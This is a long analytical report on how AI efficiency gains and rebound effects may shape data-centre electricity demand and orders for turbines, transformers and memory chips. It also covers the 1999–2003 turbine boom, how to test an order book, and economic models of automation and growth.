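The High Efficiency Case holds demand constant, which assumes that the extra efficiency causes no rebound. Any rebound would make electricity demand from very efficient AI higher than this case estimates. The cases differ most after 2030, when shortages are likely to ease. In the 2025 report, the Lift-Off Case was up to 45% above the Base Case in 2035, at about 4.4% of the world's electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. That range is narrow compared with the one in the table of elasticities above, and none of the four cases resembles a world with billions of AI workers.

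### Revisions in late 2026

The main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, changed little from the previous year despite the energy crisis in the Middle East (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The agency still expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, gives the new figure as 1,000 TWh, still about 3% of world demand. The difference from April's 950 TWh could be a small upward revision or just rounding.

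For its new outlook, the IEA used satellite images to track construction at 93 large AI sites, which together would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as the increase the IEA projects for the world's data centres by 2030.

Data centres usually draw less power than their full capacity. O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade. The projected increase in electricity use equals an average of 53 to 59 gigawatts, so the new capacity would run at a little under half its maximum on average. Owners fill their buildings with servers gradually, and they often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Multiplying announced gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year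 would therefore overstate electricity use by a factor of about two, even if developers finished every project.

Developers won't finish every data centre they plan. In Texas, requests to connect large users of electricity, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Spencer and Singh warn that only a limited and uncertain share of such requests may lead to construction.

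The global total also hides large regional differences. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026. That is about 1,000 TWh, twice what data centres will add in five years. Spencer and Singh attribute slightly less than 10% of global growth to 2030 to data centres. But in the regions where data centres cluster, they already use as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity. A wrong forecast about AI would therefore hardly affect the owner of a typical power plant in India, but it could ruin the owner of one in northern Virginia.

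### Why the mix of tasks matters

The IEA's figures for 2025 seem to allow a simple estimate of how much AI use has grown. If energy per task fell tenfold and electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, the number of tasks must have risen 15-fold (1.5 × 10). If prices also fell tenfold, this would imply an elasticity of about 1.18, slightly above the value of 1 at which electricity use would stay constant.

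The calculation is correct only if the mix of tasks stayed the same, and it did not. In measurements that Spencer and Singh adapted from the AI company Hugging Face, the chips running a medium-sized language model used 0.05 watt-hours of electricity to write a short text. The same model used about 50 watt-hours when it worked as an agent, planning and carrying out a task in several steps with lengthy reasoning at each one. The ratio depends on the agent, but it is typically in the hundreds or thousands.

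Suppose that in the first year customers make 100 text queries, each using one unit of energy. A year later a query uses 0.1 units, and customers make 300 of them, using 30 units. They have also started to use agents, and each agent task uses 10 units, 100 times as much as a query. If total electricity use has risen by 50%, to 150 units, agents must account for the other 120 units, which is 12 tasks.

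Customers now do 312 tasks, only about three times as many as before. Agents do 4% of the tasks and use 80% of the electricity. Each kind of task uses a tenth of the energy it did before, but the average energy per task has only halved. This example is closer to what seems to have happened in 2025, when the major providers reported a threefold rise in active users, although the number of tasks may have grown at a different rate.

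Training is another source of error, because AI-focused data centres use part of their electricity to train models and the tenfold fall in energy per task does not include that use. If developers trained more in 2025, an estimate based on total electricity use overstates the growth in the number of tasks. New chips and software also take time to spread, so the average data centre improves more slowly than the best one.

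The mix of uses matters even more for 2030. Ten billion text queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.7 TWh a year at 1 watt-hour each, which is a high estimate. To use the 310 TWh that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to add, people would have to make 850 billion such queries a day, or about a hundred per person. Agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each would use the same amount at 17 billion a day, or about two per person. If agents became ten times as efficient, that would rise to twenty per person, which still seems possible if companies run most of the tasks. Spencer and Singh point out that the companies planning these data centres have not said how they will divide the capacity between training, video, agents and other uses. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of the planned construction depends on agents succeeding.

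### When customers have enough

The elasticity may be high while AI is expensive and drop once customers have as much as they want. Text for people to read is one example. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day, reads 42 million words a year. An AI that uses 0.3 watt-hours for a 300-word answer could write all of it with 42 kilowatt-hours. Doing this for 6 billion adults would take about 250 TWh, roughly half of what data centres used in 2025. Kauf (2026) makes the same point in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, which says that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all adults could read. After another tenfold gain in efficiency, generating that much text would take only 25 TWh. Cheaper text would no longer increase use much, so electricity demand for text would fall.

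This limit applies to anything that needs a person's attention, including video and conversation. Agents can exceed it because they can work all day without anyone waiting for an answer or reading most of their output. A company might have a thousand agents test a product, and its staff might read only a one-page summary of the results. Human-level AI could do any cognitive work that someone will pay for, so its market would be far larger than the market for text.

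AI agents could still run out of profitable work. A company needs only so many audits, and a better product design is worth little if the factory can't make it. How long extra AI workers remain valuable depends on how well machines can replace people and equipment in the rest of the economy. Saturated demand for AI work is therefore a serious risk for forecasts in which AI remains a chat assistant. The risk is smaller for forecasts in which AI does most office work, unless physical production fails to keep up.

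### When work moves to personal devices

Data centres could also lose demand if people run AI on their own phones, laptops and cars. Small models increasingly match older large ones, particularly on narrow tasks. If human-level AI ran on 20 watts, or even on the 450-watt gaming card that Steven Byrnes considers sufficient, many people could run it at home, which would avoid data-centre fees and keep their data private. In the extreme case, total AI use could rise sharply while data-centre owners struggled to find customers.

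Data centres have a cost advantage, however, because a chip that serves many users at once makes better use of its memory than a personal device serving one. A shared chip can also stay busy day and night, while most laptops sit idle for most of the day. Customers also often choose the most capable model available, even for simple jobs, which favours the large models that only data centres can run.

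Moving AI work from data centres to devices wouldn't necessarily reduce electricity demand. A billion devices drawing 20 watts each around the clock would use 175 TWh a year, more than AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Spencer and Singh expect robots, vehicles and industrial equipment with their own AI chips to add to demand outside data centres, though they consider the amount uncertain. The shift would hurt investors in assets that only data centres use, such as a gas plant built beside one without a grid connection. A power station that sells to the grid could instead supply the homes and factories where the devices run.

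### When supply limits use

The pace at which data centres can be built limits how much rebound can raise electricity use. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that current production of the memory AI chips need can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Turbines and transformers are also scarce, and connecting a large site to the grid can take five to ten years in many places. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

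For example, suppose AI data centres use 100 TWh one year and shortages limit them to 120 TWh the next. Energy per task falls tenfold, so the data centres can do at most 12 times as many tasks. With an elasticity of 1.25, customers would want almost 18 times as many if the price also fell tenfold. The operators therefore lower the price only about 7.3-fold, which raises demand to 12 times its earlier level. Electricity use rises by 20% instead of 78%, and the operators keep the difference in price as profit.

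The same shortage would not stop electricity use from falling if the elasticity were 0.9. Customers would want only 7.9 times as many tasks even at a tenth of the price, and electricity use would fall to 79 TWh. But if some customers were still waiting for computing when efficiency improved, operators could serve them first, and electricity use might stay at the limit for a while. A full data centre today is therefore weak evidence that demand will keep up with efficiency once those customers have been served.

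Most of these limits are temporary. A new memory-chip factory takes about two years to start production, and Spencer and Singh expect the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027. High prices also encourage companies to find ways around a shortage, such as by generating power on site. Grid connections and local opposition may take longer to resolve, because they depend on regulators and voters as well as money. A power plant ordered at the end of 2026 with a lead time of three years would open after the worst of the memory shortage, just as the elasticity began to matter.

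## Estimating orders for turbines, transformers and chips

A power station earns money for as long as people use its electricity, but the company that made its turbine needs new orders, which come mainly when buyers expect electricity use to rise. An investor can therefore forecast data-centre electricity use correctly and still lose money on equipment makers.

### The accelerator principle

Economists call this the accelerator principle: orders for capital goods depend on how fast demand for the final product is growing, as well as on its level. In its simplest form:

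yearly orders = existing capacity × (growth rate + replacement rate)

The replacement rate is the share of existing equipment that wears out each year. For equipment that lasts 30 years, it is about 3.3%.

The IEA's central projection has data centres' electricity use growing from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. That is an average increase of 93 TWh each year, or about 10.6 gigawatts (GW) of average load. Suppose the power plants supplying data centres last 30 years and, to keep the arithmetic simple, always run at full output. Supplying 950 TWh a year then takes 108 GW of plants. Orders in 2030 come to 10.6 GW for growth and 3.6 GW for replacement, or 14.2 GW in total. The table gives yearly orders for four possible paths after that.

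| Electricity use after 2030 | For growth | For replacement | Total orders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by 93 TWh a year | 10.6 GW | 3.6 GW | 14.2 GW | none |
| Rises by half as much each year | 5.3 GW | 3.6 GW | 8.9 GW | −37% |
| Levels off at 950 TWh | 0 | 3.6 GW | 3.6 GW | −75% |
| Falls by 2% a year | −2.2 GW | 3.6 GW | 1.4 GW | −90% |

If use levels off, power companies sell as much electricity as before, but turbine makers lose three-quarters of these orders. If growth halves, use still reaches a new record every year, but orders fall by more than a third. The figures in gigawatts assume that plants run at full output, which real plants don't. At 60% output, each would be two-thirds higher, but the percentages would stay the same. Replacement would be slower at first, because plants built in the late 2020s won't wear out until the 2050s.

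Turbine orders are therefore extremely sensitive to the rebound effect. Suppose better algorithms and chips together cut energy per task 3.8-fold a year, and prices fall equally fast. A price elasticity of 1.07 would raise electricity use by just under 10% a year, enough to keep orders at 14.2 GW. At an elasticity of 1, electricity use would stay constant and orders would drop to 3.6 GW. At 0.97, electricity use would shrink faster than the plants wore out, and data centres would need no new ones. The differences between these elasticities are too small for anyone to measure for AI use.

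Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than turbines, so replacements make up more of their sales. If data centres replace a fifth of their chips each year and their stock of chips grows by 10% a year, a halt in growth cuts orders by a third. If owners short of money also kept chips for seven years instead of five, the total cut would be about half. If the stock had instead been growing by 50% a year, as electricity use in AI-focused data centres did in 2025, a halt in growth alone would cut orders by about 70%.

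The principle also applies to these companies' suppliers. A turbine maker buys extra machine tools and casting equipment only while it is expanding. Once its new factory is complete, it buys only replacements, even if the factory is producing a record number of turbines.

### Gas turbine orders in 2026

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh. Three companies make most of the large ones: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Jaffe (2026) compared their results for the quarter ending in June 2026. Penrod (2026) reports Siemens Energy's shipments in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

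| Company | Waiting for delivery | Signed in the quarter | Shipped in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW | 3 GW |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders | 15 GW | 6 GW |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW of large turbines | not given | not given |

At that quarter's pace, GE Vernova would need almost ten years to deliver everything, and Siemens Energy almost three. Part of the gap arises because GE Vernova counts reservations as well as firm orders, while Siemens Energy's 69 GW excludes them. Including reservations, Siemens Energy expected a total of 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

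Both companies have sold most of their production for the rest of the decade. In July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A customer who orders from Siemens Energy now will receive a turbine in 2030 or 2031 (Jendrischik, 2026, *Siemens und Siemens Energy*). Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimates that the world's factories can make 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year, compared with about 110 GW of orders (cited in Jendrischik, 2026).

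Turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova announced in late 2025 that it would raise production to 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by mid-2028. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said the same year that it would double its capacity within about two years. Siemens Energy plans to increase production every year until 2030, but its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in June that the company had already done all it could in the short term. The shortage is also attracting competitors. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Developers opening a data centre in two years can't wait until 2031 for a turbine, and Jendrischik points out that batteries, solar farms and wind farms are quicker to build. Customers who choose these instead may never return to buy turbines.

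Growth in new orders may already have slowed. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW of orders and reservations at the end of September 2025. The total reached 83 GW by the end of the year and 100 GW by March 2026, so the company signed roughly 20 GW in the first quarter, about as much as in the second. ServerNews gives 52 GW for the year up to the third-quarter results, which leaves about 12 GW for the third quarter. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also describes orders as slower. Twelve gigawatts is still more than twice what the company plans to build in a quarter, so the queue kept growing. But under the accelerator principle, new orders start to fall long before production does. Some investors fear that the boom is ending, although analysts at Bernstein consider the fear exaggerated, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Warum Siemens Energy nach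 dem Kursrutsch wieder gefragt ist* (2026).

This slowdown is easy to miss in dollar figures. GE Vernova's total orders, which include grid equipment and wind turbines, rose 96% from a year earlier to $29.3 billion in the same quarter, as FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026) reported. Part of the rise comes from higher prices. The company expects its average turbine price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, so the same spending would buy about a third less capacity. Investors can therefore estimate demand for turbines better from gigawatts ordered than from dollars.

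### Transformers and memory chips

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it for use. A new data centre needs several, whatever kind of power station supplies it. In mid-2025, Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that supplies had tightened over the year to April 2026. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030, according to Penrod.

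A slowdown in AI would probably hurt transformer makers less than turbine makers. Solar farms, car chargers and heat pumps need transformers too, and utilities in Europe and North America have many old ones to replace. In the formula, transformers therefore have a higher replacement rate and a growth rate that depends less on data centres.

The tightest chip shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor so that an AI chip can fetch a model's parameters quickly enough to keep working. The IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. It also affects turbine makers, since a data centre without chips uses hardly any electricity. When several inputs are scarce, only the scarcest one limits construction, but customers may still order the others early. Turbine orders can therefore exceed the number of turbines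 that could be used with the available memory.

The reverse can happen when the memory shortage ends. Chip deliveries could rise within months, while turbines ordered that day would take years to arrive. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2028 should therefore treat the number of turbines that makers can deliver by then as nearly fixed, and ask which other power sources could fill the gap.

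### The turbine boom of 1999 to 2003

Turbine makers have seen a surge in orders before. In the late 1990s, many US states began to let independent companies build power stations and sell electricity at market prices. These companies, known as merchant generators, borrowed heavily and ordered turbines years ahead to secure a place in the queue. Worldwide orders for gas turbines peaked at roughly 100 GW a year around 2000, though counts differ. US gas-fired capacity rose from about 195 GW in 1999 to 355 GW in 2003.

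The new plants pushed down wholesale electricity prices. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, lenders withdrew from the industry, and developers cancelled projects. By 2003 worldwide turbine orders were about a third of their peak. US gas-fired capacity grew by 60 GW in 2002 but by only 16 GW in 2004. Calpine, one of the biggest buyers of turbines, went bankrupt in 2005.

US electricity generation rose from about 3,800 TWh in 2000 to 3,880 TWh in 2003. Growth had slowed from about 2.3% a year in the 1990s to 0.7%, and merchant generators had built plants for much faster growth.

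At General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent company, sales reflected the fall in turbine orders about two years late. The power division's revenue rose from about $15 billion in 2000 to $23 billion in 2002, as it delivered turbines that customers had ordered during the boom, then fell to about $18 billion in 2003.

The buyers' dependence on investors is the closest parallel with 2026. Spencer and Singh report that leading cloud companies plan capital spending of $715 billion this year, which will use almost all the cash their businesses generate. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. A loss of confidence among lenders could therefore stop orders quickly, as it did after Enron's collapse, even if people were using more AI than ever.

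Merchant generators sold electricity, so every new plant reduced the price that all of them received. Data-centre developers mostly use the power themselves, so another turbine does not directly lower their income. But they sell computing, and its price will fall in much the same way if they all build too many data centres.

Demand outside AI is a better reason to expect a milder bust. Siemens Energy estimates a "base market" of 70 to 80 GW a year, driven by countries that are replacing coal with gas, particularly in the Middle East. Data centres would bring the total to 110 to 120 GW. If the estimate is right, customers other than data centres could keep all of today's turbine factories busy, though perhaps not the extensions now under construction. But the estimate comes from a company that sells turbines, worldwide orders were only about 40 GW a year in the late 2010s, and the base market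 could shrink too.

The makers also earn a lot from maintenance. Servicing equipment accounts for $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion in unfilled orders. Turbines need more repairs the more they run, so this income depends on how much electricity is used and would continue even if that use stopped growing.

### Testing an order book

Some orders in an order book are much firmer than others. To judge how many will turn into sales, an investor needs to know what customers have paid, what it would cost them to cancel, whether they have ordered the same thing elsewhere, and how many of them depend on AI.

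Customers usually pay a fee to reserve a production slot, then pay in instalments after they sign a firm order. Siemens Energy's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* attributes a sharp rise in its gas division's cash flow mainly to customers' advance payments, including reservation fees. The company says it converts reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average, and that this lets it benefit from rising prices. This suggests a reservation does not always fix the price, so its holder has less reason to keep it if the market weakens.

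Suppose a turbine costs $200 million and the buyer has paid $20 million, which the maker keeps if the buyer cancels. The buyer still owes $180 million, so cancelling is better for them if the turbine's value to them falls more than 10% below its price. If cancelling also incurred a $40 million fee, the value would have to fall more than 30% below the price. Without the fee, a buyer who had already paid $120 million would cancel only if the value fell more than 60% below the price. Old orders are therefore safer than new ones, because buyers have usually paid more towards them, and an order book that has grown quickly contains many new orders. General Electric collected large cancellation fees after the last boom, but such fees compensate the maker only for the lost sale and don't give the factory other work.

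Long queues encourage double ordering. A developer who needs one turbine in 2029 may reserve slots with two makers and cancel one later. A utility and a data-centre company may each order turbines for the same site. When the queue shortens, many customers cancel their spare reservations at about the same time. With 110 GW of orders and 65 GW of factory capacity, the shortage would disappear if about 40% of orders were duplicates.

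Nobody publishes the share of duplicate orders, but investors can compare orders with construction. In the United States, satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned gas plants at data centres, according to Spencer and Singh. Some agreements are conditional from the start, such as those data-centre operators had made by the end of 2025 to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors. The first reactors are not due to open until around 2030.

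The expected growth of data centres provides another check on turbine forecasts. Siemens Energy's forecast implies that data centres will need 30 to 50 GW of turbines a year, but the IEA expects only 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, or about 24 GW a year. Gas plants at data centres need 30% to 70% more capacity than the load they serve, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so giving every new data centre its own gas plant would take 31 to 41 GW of turbines a year. But Spencer and Singh expect only 15 to 27 GW of such plants in total by 2030, and the grid will supply most other data centres with a mixture of gas, wind, solar, nuclear and coal power. Either the turbine makers expect much faster growth after 2030 than the IEA does, or some of their customers will not need the turbines they have reserved.

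Published figures for the share of orders that depend on data centres vary widely, largely because they measure different things:

- About 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are data-centre operators, according to ServerNews. This counts customers, and one operator may order far more than a small utility.
- The largest cloud companies accounted for about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations in October 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle News.
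- US data centres accounted for around 60% of the 14 GW of turbines that Siemens Energy had sold by the third quarter of its 2025 financial year, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*.
- Data-centre developers now place most of Siemens Energy's new turbine orders, one of its sales executives said in spring 2026, as Jendrischik reports.

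Siemens Energy also calls its demand "well-diversified", which could be true of its whole order book even if data centres dominate the newest orders. An investor needs to know data centres' share of all undelivered gigawatts. That figure would be too low if it left out utilities that buy turbines to supply data centres.

With these figures, an investor can estimate how a fall in AI spending would affect a turbine maker. A maker might have 60 GW of firm orders, 30% of them for data centres, and 40 GW of reservations, 60% of them for data centres. If data-centre customers cancelled a quarter of their firm orders and three-quarters of their reservations, its backlog would shrink from 100 GW to about 78 GW. At 20 GW a year, the factory would still have almost four years of work, or more than six if it received 8 GW of new orders a year. However, an extension due to open in the third year would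 have few turbines to build.

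## Choosing an economic model of automation

Turbine and transformer makers sell to the whole economy as well as to data centres, and economists disagree widely about how AI will affect economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares ten-year forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts are nearly a quadrillion dollars apart. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how far machines can replace people, and those assumptions also determine the demand for power plants and factories.

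### The task-based model

Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the example of tilling soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. The amount of any task that gets done is:

amount = machines × output per machine + workers × output per worker

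Within a task, machines can replace workers completely, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. If a machine costs $50 an hour and does 10 units of work an hour, each unit costs $5. A worwho earns $20 an hour and does 2 units an hour costs $10 per unit, so the firm uses the machine.

A second formula combines the tasks into total output:

output = (sum of wᵢ × xᵢ^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs tasks in almost fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs one driver for each van. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, but when σ is above 1 the economy can manage without any one task if it has enough of the others. The formula is undefined when σ is 1, so economists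 use a weighted geometric average instead.

### When half the tasks become nearly free

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, by weight, and people keep doing the other half. At first the economy does one unit of every task, so output is also 1. AI then becomes so cheap that the economy does 10, 100 or a million times as much of the automated half, while the human half stays the same.

| Increase in automated tasks | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
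|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If AI automates half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can never exceed twice its initial level, however cheap AI becomes. If all the workers that AI replaced move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people do each one and the limit rises to four times the initial level. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit.

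The elasticity of substitution, σ, also affects whether more efficient AI reduces electricity demand. When AI work is a small part of the economy, the price elasticity of demand for it is roughly equal to σ. Setting σ at 0.5 therefore means assuming that efficiency gains reduce electricity use, because demand for AI work grows too little to offset the savings. Electricity use could still rise if AI kept taking over new tasks.

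### What happens to the return on physical capital

Owners of AI chips fare very differently in these cases. Suppose the same number of chips becomes 100 times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of automated work collapses, so the automated half's share of total income drops from 50% to 1% and each chip earns 96% less than before. With an elasticity of 2, the share rises to 91% and each chip earns 55 times as much.

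Owners of power stations and factories are less exposed to this collapse, because they can benefit from cheap AI without supplying it. At an elasticity of 0.5, total income from the half of tasks that AI can't do almost quadruples. If that half consists of physical work, much of the gain could go to whoever owns the scarce equipment.

A simple way to include such equipment is to treat it as a partner to all tasks:

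output = (combined tasks)^(2/3) × (physical capital)^(1/3)

In this version, physical capital always receives a third of total income. If the combined tasks double, as they nearly do at an elasticity of 0.5, output and the earnings of each existing asset both rise by 59% before any new capital is built. The higher return attracts investment until physical capital has doubled and the return has fallen to its original level. At an elasticity of 2, the combined tasks rise thirtyfold and earnings per asset rise almost tenfold. Demand for physical capital eventually rises thirtyfold, or less if fast growth also raises interest rates.

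Under the accelerator principle, a limit on output hurts equipment makers even if a large boom comes first. Suppose output and physical capital both quadruple over ten years, growing about 15% a year, and then return to 3% growth. If a thirtieth of the equipment wears out each year, yearly orders fall 65%, from 18.2% of the capital stock to 6.3%.

### Small gains over ten years

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known low estimate of how much AI will raise productivity. He assumes that AI can help with about a fifth of tasks, that companies will find it profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years, and that it will cut labour costs by 27% in the tasks where they use it. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so multiplying these four shares gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

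That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Spencer and Singh report Acemoglu's range for GDP as 0.92% to 1.6% over ten years, which is higher because companies also invest more when they become more productive. If physical capital grows in line with GDP, demand for it will rise by at most 1.6% over the decade. The elasticity of substitution hardly matters for a change this small.

Other economists get larger results from the same method. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and calculated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 US industries and arrives at up to 0.9 points. The key assumption in all these estimates is that AI makes existing work cheaper over a fixed ten-year period. None of them includes AI workers that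 companies can copy in unlimited numbers.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that machines can't yet do and that limits total output. How tight the limit is depends on the share of tasks that people still do. If machines do unlimited amounts of everything else and all workers move to the remaining tasks, the limit is:

maximum output = (share of tasks people still do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

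The table gives the result for an elasticity of 0.5, along with the lower limit that applies if workers can't change tasks.

| Share of tasks people still do | Limit if workers stay in their old tasks | Limit if workers all move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In Damon Binder's example, people still do one task in twenty, and output can grow only twentyfold even though workers move to the remaining tasks. The example assumes that tasks are combined in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero. If people do none of the tasks, there is no limit at any value of σ. For a forecaster who expects AI to automate nearly everything, the last few per cent of tasks therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

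Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of model in 2019 to explain how automation could continue for centuries without growth speeding up. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1% a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the limit on output rises by about 2% a year, which is close to the long-run growth of US income per person. They showed that bottlenecks could restrain the effect of AI, but that growth could become explosive if AI automated all production of goods and ideas. They studied which outcomes are possible and gave no headline forecast.

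Jones and Tonetti used US industry data and asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks companies had automated each year, a method they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. But if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines alone achieved little because the tasks still done by hand limited production. If that pattern continues, sellers of capital goods have more to gain from new uses for machines than from making machines better at the tasks they already do.

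The forecast assumes an elasticity well below 1. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, so that date marks when the last bottleneck task disappears and the model no longer applies.

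Jones (2026) makes the same argument about research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. This example is weaker than it once was, because AI systems now find proofs of famous conjectures with little human guidance. The argument still applies to fields in which someone has to run a laboratory or get a permit.

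Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute how soon the bottlenecks will disappear. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because automation will happen earlier than they allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

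The evidence on elasticity favours the economists, at least for the past. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.4 to 0.5. That estimate measures how industries responded when machines could do only some tasks, so it can't show how many tasks will still need people in 2035.

### Growth after full automation

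In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the transition to AI that can do every human task. They rank tasks by complexity, and machines take over more complex tasks as computing improves. Wages rise while companies build machines faster than they automate tasks, because workers remain scarce. If automation gets ahead, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall. The long-run outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually do them all, but an endless supply of harder tasks could keep people employed forever.

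Spencer and Singh report that Korinek and Suh's scenarios range from 2% growth a year under business as usual to 18% with human-level AI. As Binder explains, fast growth is possible because machines no longer need scarce workers. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so the return on capital doesn't fall as the capital stock grows. For example, if $1 of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 7% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 18% a year. A fixed supply of land or minerals would eventually slow this growth.

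Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* concentrates on computing. In his model, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing, so the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as performing music. In the long run, growth comes from adding computing, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. By the earlier estimate, an H100 and its electricity cost 82 cents an hour, so someone whose job one H100 could do would earn that much.

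Restrepo's main result is that the economy grows as fast as computing does, so it doesn't give a single percentage. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, but the economy could not grow at that rate for long. Chip makers can expand quickly today because AI uses a small share of the world's electricity, equipment and savings. Once computing dominated the economy, its growth would depend on how fast people or robots could build chip factories and power stations. Investors in heavy assets could use Restrepo's model to judge how valuable computing would be, but they would need another method to estimate how fast it could grow.

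### The GATE model of investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects automation to investment decisions. In GATE, the computing available to train and run AI determines the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI begins to automate new tasks at a ten-thousandth of the computing needed for full automation, each tenfold increase in computing automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. AI workers join people in doing these tasks, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more computing, better AI research and ordinary physical capital.

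Its production formula is:

output = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined amount of all tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. K is physical capital other than computers, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A is the general level of technology, which Epoch AI holds constant. The exponents α and μ are the income shares of K and F. Users can choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately or not at all. These options correspond to the two limits in the table of bottleneck tasks.

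Expanding the stock of physical capital quickly costs extra:

cost of new capital = amount added × (1 + a × amount added ÷ (2 × existing stock))

The constant a is roughly the number of years the economy would need to double its capital without serious difficulty. If a is five years, adding 10% to the stock in one year costs 25% more than usual, and adding 50% costs 125% more. The recent rise in turbine prices fits this pattern. But GATE has no prices, so it treats the extra cost as lost resources, whereas in a real market part of that cost becomes profit for turbine makers.

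In Epoch AI's results, yearly investment in computing exceeds 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level in early 2025. Growth rises from its usual 3% a year to between 6% and 60% during automation. Most of the investment comes before AI produces much, because future automation would be so valuable. Chip factories and data centres therefore take resources from conventional capital at first. A steelworks owner might find it harder to raise money early in the boom, even though faster growth would later increase demand for steel.

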